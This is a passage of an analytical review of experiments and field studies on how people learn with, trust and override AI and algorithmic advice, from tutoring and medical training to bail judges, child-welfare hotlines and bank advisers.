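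In the second experiment, people took a short screening test before anyone used the AI, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in how often people skipped problems could have been. The evidence that people solved fewer problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up more often, though the reading experiment found both effects.

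The researchers suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder than before, but the experiments did not test this. Pay may offer a less worrying explanation. Participants earned about $3 whatever they answered, and a commenter on Glessmer's page argues that flat pay rewards speed and that people who have just lost a tool they were encouraged to use have little reason to start working harder. Both groups were paid the same, so pay alone can't explain the difference between them, but it may explain why losing the tool led some people to stop trying. The researchers also tested people straight after removing the AI and don't know whether the effect would last until the next day.

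### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The table compares their results on the final three problems with those of people who had no AI.

| Use of the AI during practice | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
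| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are safe and answers are not. Those who said they hadn't used it (third row) solved far more problems than people who never had access to it. Most of them had not sent the AI a single message, so they can't have learned anything from it. More able or more determined people were probably more likely to leave it alone.

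The same kind of difference may separate people who wanted hints from people who wanted answers. All the groups did about equally well on a test before practice, which counts against this, but the test had three easy problems and could not show much about who would persist with hard ones. The researchers say that these comparisons may not be causal. Testing whether hints are better requires randomly assigning who can get answers and who can get only hints.

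In their mathematics experiment, Bastani and colleagues gave one group a version of GPT-4 instructed to encourage students to work on the problem and to avoid simply giving the answer. These students did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. The guided version avoided the harm but taught them no more than ordinary practice, although they believed it had taught them more.

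*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes two five-week physics experiments with 387 high-school students. In the first, 121 students had to take the system's help. Low-achieving students who received AI-generated hints towards a solution improved by 0.67 standard deviations, while middle-achieving students who received ordinary workbook answers got worse by 0.54. High-achieving students made no measurable gain in physics and became worse at managing their own study. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results suggest that the same help can benefit a struggling student and hinder a strong one.

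Another approach is to let learners ask for help but guide what they ask for. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested such a tool for problem-solving. Scores on a knowledge test rose by 1.9 points with the tool and 1.2 points without it. That difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the tool improved retention of knowledge. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would have just pasted in the code and then pasted back the reply.

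Since Gajos and Mamykina's work, several experiments have found that learners do better when the AI withholds the answer than when it supplies one. There is less evidence that such help teaches more than practice without AI. Learners did better with Fischer and colleagues' tutor than when studying alone, but the tutor explained a text and did not help with exercises. A bank that wants its trainees to learn could reasonably hide the AI's "refuse" recommendation during practice. It should still compare them with trainees who have no AI, since a tool that withholds answers can do less harm than one that gives them and still teach nothing extra.

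### AI feedback through a human instructor

In the studies so far, learners dealt with the AI directly. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, a 2025 trial by Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, tested whether learners do better when an expert passes on what the AI has detected. The researchers randomly assigned 88 medical students to three kinds of instruction and analysed the results of 87.

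The students removed a simulated brain tumour with instruments that gave them a sense of touch. An AI system assessed their technique five times a second, including how hard they pressed and how likely they were to cause bleeding. It recorded an error when they strayed too far from the experts' standard for more than a second. The students made six five-minute practice attempts and received feedback on the second to fifth. As a test, they then performed a longer, more realistic operation without feedback. The score ran from −1 (novice level) to 1 (expert level).

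| Who gave the feedback | Choice of words | Average score on the realistic operation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tutor | The tutor's standard phrases | −0.35 |
| A trainee neurosurgeon alerted by the AI | The same standard phrases | −0.32 |
| A trainee neurosurgeon alerted by the AI | The instructor's own words, adapted to the student | −0.14 |

Students whose instructor could adapt the feedback did better than both other groups. Hearing the standard phrases from a person made almost no difference on this operation, so the instructor's freedom to adapt the feedback seems to have mattered more than having a person there. But one instructor gave all the adapted feedback and two others read out the standard phrases, so the instructor who adapted it may have been a better teacher.

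The advantage was also less consistent than the table suggests. On the last practice attempt, which had no feedback either, the groups' overall scores did not differ measurably. The same AI system detected errors during practice and scored the final operation, so the trial measured success by the AI's criteria. Because every group received feedback, the trial can't show how much students would have learned from practice alone. In an earlier trial at the same laboratory, the AI tutor produced better results than experts who could not see its measurements. Together, the two trials suggest that human instructors benefit from the AI's data and can add to it.

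Students who received adapted feedback scored better than students with the AI tutor, but they reported more frustration and found the task more mentally demanding. Comfort during training is a poor guide to learning. This also fits the chess players, who won more games with the button but learned less.

This trial varied who gave the feedback and how it was worded. The instructor could depart from the AI's wording, but all groups of students had the same freedom to decline an instruction. To test the effect of that freedom, researchers would have to give all trainees the same advice in the same words, allow a random half to reject it, and then test everyone without the advice. Some of the advice would also have to be wrong, because otherwise trainees could not learn when rejecting it is justified.

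## Learning how far to trust the advice

A trainee who has learned to judge loan files doesn't necessarily know which of the model's recommendations to reject. She can practise judging files without any AI, but she also needs to learn how often the model is wrong and in what kind of file. Someone who judges files well enough to pass an unaided test will catch some of the model's mistakes, but she could still accept a mistaken "refuse" because she doesn't know that the model ignores letters.

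### What an officer would have to see

To learn the model's weaknesses from experience, a loan officer has to find out how cases turned out, connect each outcome with the model's advice, and see enough mistakes to notice what they have in common. This is difficult in lending. If she follows a mistaken recommendation to refuse a loan, she won't find out that the applicant would have repaid it. A bad loan may take two years to fail, and by then she may have forgotten the advice.

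A user also has few mistakes to learn from when the model is accurate. If it is right 95% of the time, its mistakes occur at random, and she learns the right answer for every file, she will see an average of one mistake in every 20 files.

| Files with a known right answer | Mistakes she would see on average | Chance that she sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 36% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% |
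| 100 | 5 | 1% |

She can learn little from seeing the model get through 20 files without a mistake, because a model that was only 90% accurate would do the same 12% of the time.

Finding a pattern in the model's mistakes takes even longer. Suppose one file in ten contains a letter like the supermarket's, and the model is wrong in 23% of those files and 3% of the others, so its overall accuracy is still 95%. In 100 files, she would see about two mistakes in files with a letter and about three in files without one. Unless she remembers that only ten files had letters, she may conclude that letters make no difference.

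People may also check an accurate tool less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### Physicians who saw every outcome

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) removed most of these obstacles. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. The researchers told them that an AI had classified each patient's sensitivity to a new drug as high or low. The physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

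The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues counted 50 as the correct rating in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

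| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians in the first experiment should have given every patient the drug. They withheld it from 44% of the "lowly sensitive" patients, so each physician lost an average of between six and seven recoveries in that group, compared with fewer than two in the "highly sensitive" group.

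The physicians' own choices also made the labels look right. Because they gave "highly sensitive" patients the drug more often, about 19 of those 30 patients would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. To see that the labels were wrong, physicians had to compare only the patients who had taken the drug. In the second experiment, they also had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, so some physicians may have rated how often treated patients recovered. Software could make these comparisons, though the experiments did not test that.

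Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the AI was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. Still, the physicians' ratings of the drug should have reflected the recoveries they saw. The experiments show that physicians failed to lower their trust enough when the evidence contradicted the labels. They can't show that physicians trust an AI's labels more than anyone else's, because no group received the same labels from another source. They also can't show whether physicians could tell right labels from wrong ones, since none of the labels contained any information.

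### Errors that outlast the AI

People can also learn to repeat an AI's mistakes. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to decide whether pictures of tissue showed an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest the colours were reversed. A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled one type, in which 60% of the cells were one colour and 40% the other. Participants could catch this mistake by looking carefully at the picture.

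In the first experiment, 169 psychology students each saw ten of these critical samples. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of them, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The other two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a second phase.

| | Critical samples misclassified in the first phase | Critical samples misclassified in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
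| Second experiment: with the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: with the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed. They may have needed time to start paying close attention again, or have learned a wrong rule. Results from samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer, offer some support for the second explanation. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI classified on average 3.7 of five such samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 among people who had not used it yet. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but they tested people in the same session.

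The last row of the table shows the difference between the two kinds of learning most clearly. Its participants had already learned the task, since they classified 93% of the critical samples correctly on their own. The researchers expected this practice to protect them, but their error rate rose to 37% once the AI began to advise them. The trainee teachers in Yan's experiment did resist misleading advice, but they had to record a judgment on each case before they saw the recommendation. Being able to do a task alone may not help much if the tool lets people accept its advice without first judging the case themselves.

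In the second experiment, 58% of participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors, as did 81% of all participants in the third. Knowing that an AI is sometimes wrong therefore does not ensure that people reject its wrong answers. The averages probably combine people who copied nearly every mistake with others who copied almost none.

Later research supports the general finding. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that when people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, their bias grew after seeing an AI's answers but not after seeing other people's. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that a warning reduced the bias people picked up. It also describes clinicians who unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions.

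### How mistakes on one task affect another

A tool may do several jobs and be better at some than others. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether people judge the tool separately on each job. Their 611 online participants played farmers who had to forecast how much water two invented crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants received a hint about which of these mattered for the easy crop, but had to work it out themselves for the hard one.

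Participants first studied 20 of the AI's past forecasts for each crop next to the right answers, then made ten practice forecasts with feedback on both their own forecasts and the AI's. This gave them 30 examples of the AI's performance on each crop, far more direct feedback than a loan officer gets. In ten paid rounds, they then chose for each crop whether to submit their own forecast or delegate to the AI without seeing its answer.

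The researchers varied whether the AI forecast both crops' water needs as well as possible or made large systematic errors on one crop. They also varied the unpredictable, random part of each crop's needs, which was either small and constant or usually zero but occasionally large. The table shows how often people delegated a crop that the AI forecast well.

| Crop and random variation | The AI was also good at the other crop | The AI was poor at the other crop |
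|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, small constant variation | 46% | 35% |
| Easy crop, rare large variation | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, small constant variation | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop, rare large variation | 71% | 82% |

The AI's errors on the hard crop made people less willing to delegate the easy one, although the AI was just as accurate on the easy crop as before. This hurt their results, because their own forecasts for the easy crop missed by about 8 or 9 units and the AI's by about 3. When large variation was rare, errors on the hard crop did not measurably change people's estimates of the AI's advantage on the easy crop, but people still delegated the easy crop less. They seem to have acted on a general impression of the AI that conflicted with what they knew about its accuracy.

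The bottom row shows the opposite effect, which surprised the researchers. People delegated the hard crop more when the AI was poor at the easy one. The contrast may have made the AI's record on the hard crop more noticeable, but the experiment did not test this. The drop from 78% to 73% could be due to chance.

Participants could tell good and bad forecasts apart to some extent, especially when they understood the task. When the AI was poor at the easy crop, people who forecast that crop better than the AI delegated it 10–20% of the time, while those who forecast it worse delegated it about 55% of the time. When the AI was poor at the hard crop, everyone delegated less, regardless of how accurate their own forecasts were.

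*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly found that people carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next and adjust them too little within each task. This matters for products of uneven quality. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) studied one example, writing assistants that work better in some languages than in others.

### Medical students who trained with the AI

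Practice with an AI can improve how people use it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Tutor?*, ran a field experiment with 336 second-year medical students at a hospital in China. After a lecture on lung disease, the students watched a 25-minute lesson based on real cases. For half of them, the lesson included an AI's markings on ten scans and its estimates of the chance of cancer. All the students then judged 30 other scans, and half of each group had the AI's help. Fifteen of these scans showed cancer, which the hospital confirmed after surgery, and 15 showed harmless growths that had not changed in three years.

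The published estimates imply these results:

| AI in the lesson | AI in the test | Correct diagnoses | Cancers identified | Harmless growths identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | 79% | 57% |
| Yes | No | 71% | 75% | 67% |
| No | Yes | 75% | 71% | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 83% | 79% |

Students who had the AI in both the lesson and the test were the most accurate. Students who had it in only one made more correct diagnoses than those who never had it, but they also missed more cancers. The AI alone was right on about 85% of the scans, and no group did better.

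Among students who had the AI during the test, those who had also trained with it rejected its right answers less often (15.5% of cases, compared with 22.8%). They rejected its wrong answers about as often as the others did (65.5%, compared with 66.7%). Training with the AI therefore made students better overall at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because they accepted more right answers without accepting measurably more wrong ones. The AI was wrong on only four or five scans, so the experiment could have missed a change of several percentage points, in either direction, in how often students caught its mistakes.

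He and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that students gained a better understanding, because greater familiarity alone should have made them accept more wrong advice too. But the lesson also made students slightly better at diagnosing scans without the AI, which should have helped them reject wrong advice. If it also raised their trust in the AI, the two effects could have produced the same pattern by cancelling out when the advice was wrong and reinforcing each other when it was right. The students gave only one answer per scan, so the researchers can't tell who changed their mind because of the AI.

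An AI that is 85% accurate would be wrong on only one or two of ten typical training cases. A bank could show its trainees a higher share of mistakes than they would see in normal work, such as ten wrong recommendations in 40 files. This would make patterns in the mistakes easier to find, but trainees might conclude that the model is wrong a quarter of the time, so the bank would also have to tell them the true error rate.

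### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

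Cadets changed their answers less often than the public, and the adviser's description affected them more. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases, respectively. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI.

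Kahn and colleagues interpret these results as better-calibrated trust. It is generally sensible to consider how well an adviser has been tested, but the researchers varied the description of the adviser independently of whether the advice was correct. Advisers described as well tested were therefore no more likely to be right, so the cadets' response to the description doesn't show that they could tell right advice from wrong.

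The cadets also identified more of the practice aircraft correctly, 77% compared with 52% for the public, which was barely better than guessing. Someone who recognises an aircraft has good reason to ignore advice that contradicts her, even if she knows nothing about how the advice is produced. The cadets' lower rate of over-reliance may therefore reflect skill at identifying aircraft, knowledge of AI, or both.

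The Defense One headline is too strong, because the researchers did not assign anyone to training. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the cadets also differed from the public sample in nationality, sex and scientific education. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference.

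Other military personnel have been reluctant to trust AI. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting tool. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, but explanations reduced it. Trusting the tool more would improve their decisions only if they could still recognise its wrong targets.

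## Overrides in courts, public services and firms

A judge who wrongly overrides an AI may jail someone harmless or release someone who goes on to commit a crime, whereas a participant who does so in an experiment may lose a few cents.

### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. Pretrial officers could also suggest an override if a supervisor agreed. They did this in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention.

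Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release for 84% of defendants, judges still overrode it slightly more often to detain (about ten in every 100 cases) than to release (about nine).

A judge may override the algorithm because she is willing to release more people than its designers were, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction. To isolate that skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if she had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

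This estimate is subject to the selective labels problem, since nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show how such defendants behave after release. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given score.

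At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, but the margin of error runs from about 41% to 97%. The 90% figure also appears in the abstract of the later version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and Angelova and colleagues still describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

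The estimates even suggest that the judges could have lowered the misconduct rate by releasing everyone. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%. Together, these figures imply a rate for the detained defendants of:

(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 9%

By this estimate, the judges detained people who were safer than those they released. But given the margin of error on the 14.7%, the rate among the detained could be as high as about 20%, so the judges may have done better than this.

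The judges were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct. They might still have had other aims, but the pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at new violent crime or weighted each offence by its cost to society. A more serious limit is that the judges had little information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants and hear from lawyers might learn more that isn't in the algorithm's data.

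### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Skilled judges overrode it no less often than the rest, and did so at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. This suggests that skilled judges differed from the rest in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

To test this, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The skilled judges' decisions were more accurate than these predictions, so the other things they considered seem to have helped. The less skilled judges' decisions were less accurate than the predictions.

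The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they also released fewer defendants in unrelated cases. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, shows their release rate about 12 percentage points lower two work periods later. Skilled judges showed no such drop. In a survey, less skilled judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while skilled judges said they gave more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

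Skilled judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling as a condition of release. If treatment helps people turn up in court, part of these judges' success came from helping defendants rather than predicting their behaviour. A court that replaced the judge with an algorithm that chooses only between release and detention would lose that benefit.

The "high-skill" group in these comparisons can include judges who probably did worse than the algorithm. The researchers could not reliably measure each judge's performance, so they counted a judge as "high-skill" if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. A judge with an 85% chance of having done worse would qualify. The comparisons are therefore between judges who were at least 90% likely to have done worse than the algorithm and everyone else, not between the bottom 90% of judges and the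 top 10%.

A court would struggle to identify skilled judges from their backgrounds, because experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this could be due to chance because the researchers tested several characteristics. Past performance was a better guide, since judges who did badly against the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too. If each judge had heard enough cases, a court could use these records to decide which judges need training or closer review.

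### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge an algorithm's risk report in randomly selected bail hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as the first known of its kind in a real criminal court. The report contained three risk scores and a recommendation, which the judge could follow or override. She could require cash bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

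In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the algorithm produced a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge did not see it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) could therefore count how often her decisions differed from recommendations she had not seen.

| | The judge did not see the advice | The judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm recommended cash bail, and the judge chose a signature bond | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
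| The algorithm recommended a signature bond, and the judge chose cash bail | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| All decisions that differed from the advice | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

The judge made the decision the algorithm would have recommended in 70% of cases without seeing its advice. Showing her the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to about three-quarters of cases. A court with only the right-hand column would conclude that she followed the algorithm that often, because it would not know how often she agreed without the advice. The advice also left her overall use of cash bail almost unchanged, at 25.6% of cases with it and 25.2% without it.

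To test whether the advice improved the judge's decisions, the researchers considered two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and accepting a signature bond from someone who then missed court. The court can't observe the first kind, but because the reports were assigned to cases at random, the researchers could still work out whether they changed the total number of errors.

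Let *F* be the share of defendants who receive a signature bond and then miss court, *C* the share who receive cash bail, and *m* the share who would miss court if everyone received a signature bond. The court knows *F* and *C* but not *m*. The judge rightly requires cash bail from *m* − *F* of the defendants, so she wrongly requires it from *C* − (*m* − *F*). Adding the two kinds of error gives:

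*error rate* = *F* + *C* − (*m* − *F*) = 2*F* + *C* − *m*

Since *m* is the same in both groups on average, subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels it out. The researchers can therefore tell whether the report made the judge wrong more or less often, but not how often she was wrong. This assumes that the report affects defendants' behaviour only through her decision.

The report did not measurably change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the court had always followed the algorithm, it would have made more errors about missed court dates and new violent crime, largely because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

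### Why the two courts seem to disagree

In Wisconsin, the judge did better than the algorithm, while in the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse. Part of the difference comes from the method of comparison. The Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, but the judge required it from only 25%. A harsher rule can produce more errors even if it is equally good at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

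Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released on a signature bond, and that a quarter of the defendants given cash bail are among those 20, whoever makes the decision.

| | Receive cash bail | Would have missed court | Would have behaved well | Receive a signature bond and miss court | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides | 24 | 6 | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| The algorithm decides | 36 | 9 | 27 | 11 | 38 |

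The algorithm makes six more errors only because it is harsher. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in harshness by comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate. Both findings could hold in the same court, where following every recommendation might make decisions worse, but using the risk scores to choose whom to release, while keeping the judges' own release rate, might make them better.

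Pretrial algorithms also make many mistakes that a judge could correct. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, reports that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure of how well they rank people. The measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random defendant who goes on to miss court or reoffend than to a random one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1.

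Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, although Albright found a larger effect on borderline cases in Kentucky. They also find little evidence on when overrides improve decisions. The studies in Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city provide some, but neither can show whether a particular override was right.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

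In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In 2016, the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close such a case without investigating it.

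The tool then malfunctioned. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and examined what workers had done when the displayed score was wrong. No ethics board would allow an experiment that deliberately gave child-welfare workers false scores, so the fault provided rare evidence of how they respond to errors.

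Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and they and their supervisors overrode the label in the other 34%. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time. Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

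The investigations suggest these were good decisions. When workers investigated a case with a score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher, the county offered services to the family more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for the other cases in that range.

The evidence on cases wrongly labelled mandatory is less impressive. Workers still investigated 57% of them, compared with about 45% of all cases in the study. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a case just below the line for a mandatory investigation may still need one. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the algorithm should have produced, and that intended score could itself be wrong about a family.

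It is also unclear whether workers noticed the errors. A worker who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would appear to correct many of its mistakes. The tool clearly had some influence, because workers investigated 71% of cases that deserved the mandatory label after the county introduced the tool, up from 58% before. Yet they investigated such cases about equally often when the fault made the displayed score far too low, which the displayed scores can't explain. Having the tool may have made workers look more closely at the records, even when its score was wrong.

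*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) offers some support for this idea. In a randomised trial (N = 4,681), child-protection workers received an algorithm's advice while deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm led them to focus on information that complemented it. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, but they projected this rather than testing it on cases the algorithm decided by itself.

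De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the Allegheny workers did well because they could look up the original records, which showed the correct information even when the tool had read a zero, and because they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Workers hired since may never have practised without a score, and might be worse at recognising a wrong one. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, which may also have helped. A list of the facts behind a score could have exposed the false zeros, but it could also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

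### Advisers who decide what a student needs

An algorithm can also identify a person who needs attention and leave the response to a professional. Georgia State University used this arrangement in a trial with 1,037 first-year students. Half received standard advising, while the others had specially trained advisers, regular reviews of their degree plans and an early-warning system that estimated how much support each student needed. After six years, the second group's graduation rate was 7% higher.

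In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) asked whether the advisers' own judgment contributed to this success. In logs of 5,269 meetings, advisers had recorded which of 20 types of action they took, such as correcting a student's schedule or sending them to career counselling. Their notes covered money problems, personal circumstances and career plans, which the university's administrative data did not fully capture.

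Schechtman and colleagues compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm and checked whether advisers' actions were linked to the students' later results. Suppose two students have the same grades and background, and an adviser sends only one of them to career counselling. If students sent to counselling regularly do better or worse than similar students who aren't, the advisers may have known something that the data did not show. Five types of action showed such a link. The researchers estimate that advisers plausibly used such knowledge to choose two-thirds of their actions.

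Passing the test only makes expert judgment plausible, because advice that helped everyone would also pass, even if the advisers handed it out at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind can't establish expert judgment by themselves. If the researchers applied the test to all 20 types, about one would pass by chance.

The study also can't show how often advisers overrode the algorithm. The university's past risk predictions were not available, and the algorithm did not recommend actions for the advisers to reject. The trial tested the whole programme, so the higher graduation rate could have come from the training, the meetings or the early warnings. None of the ten other institutions that took part had a significant improvement, so buying the same software doesn't guarantee the same result.

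### Merchants who overrode sales forecasts

Firms can evaluate overrides more easily than courts can, because they can often measure the result in money. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override recommendations from a data-driven tool. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the merchants overrode 71% of the recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.8%.

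Overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales and lowered it for products in decline. A forecasting model has little sales history for a new product, so a merchant who has talked to customers or suppliers may have better information. The model has years of data for an old product, so the merchant has less to add. The retailer could therefore let merchants change forecasts for newer products and restrict changes for older ones, though it would have to test that rule separately.

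Employees may also override a tool because they want something different from what it was designed to achieve. At Alibaba's warehouses, the algorithm that recommended box sizes lacked information on which items could be folded or compressed, so workers sometimes corrected it by fitting an order into a smaller box. At other times they chose a larger box than recommended, perhaps because it was easier to pack, although this may cost the company more.

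In hiring too, managers who more often overrode an algorithm ended up with worse employees, according to research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that Angelova and colleagues cite. As with the judges, this doesn't mean every override was a mistake.

### Bankers with the final say

Customers may care whether a person was involved in the advice they receive, even if that person does not improve it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied this with one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained a model to give advice on investing in personal loans. Bankers then saw the model's advice and made the final decision on what the bank would tell customers. The bankers changed the kind of advice considerably, but its average quality did not fall.

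The researchers then invited customers at the bank's branches to invest money provided for the study. After making a first choice, each customer was randomly given one of three kinds of advice: the model's own advice, the advice that bankers had produced with the model, or the same joint advice with no mention of the model's role.

Customers followed joint advice from a banker and the model more closely than the model's own, particularly for riskier investments, and they earned more as a result. But they followed advice about as closely when they thought it came only from a banker, so they don't seem to have believed that the joint advice was better than a banker's alone. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more emotionally comfortable with the advice.

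For this bank, the banker's final say was useful even though it did not raise the average quality of the advice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a human with the final say can make customers more willing to accept an algorithm's advice "for better or worse". If the model had recommended poor investments and the bankers had failed to correct them, customers might have lost more money because a banker had approved the advice.

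### When human oversight makes a bad tool look safe

Green makes a similar objection to laws that require a human to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these laws expect of them, but that the requirement still reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have had to reject. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

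The Allegheny case is good evidence against the first step, because workers and supervisors rejected many wrong scores that a fully automated system would have acted on. The Wisconsin judge also avoided errors that the algorithm would have made. Even in the mid-Atlantic city, some judges improved on the algorithm, though the results for most judges there show that Green's concern is justified.

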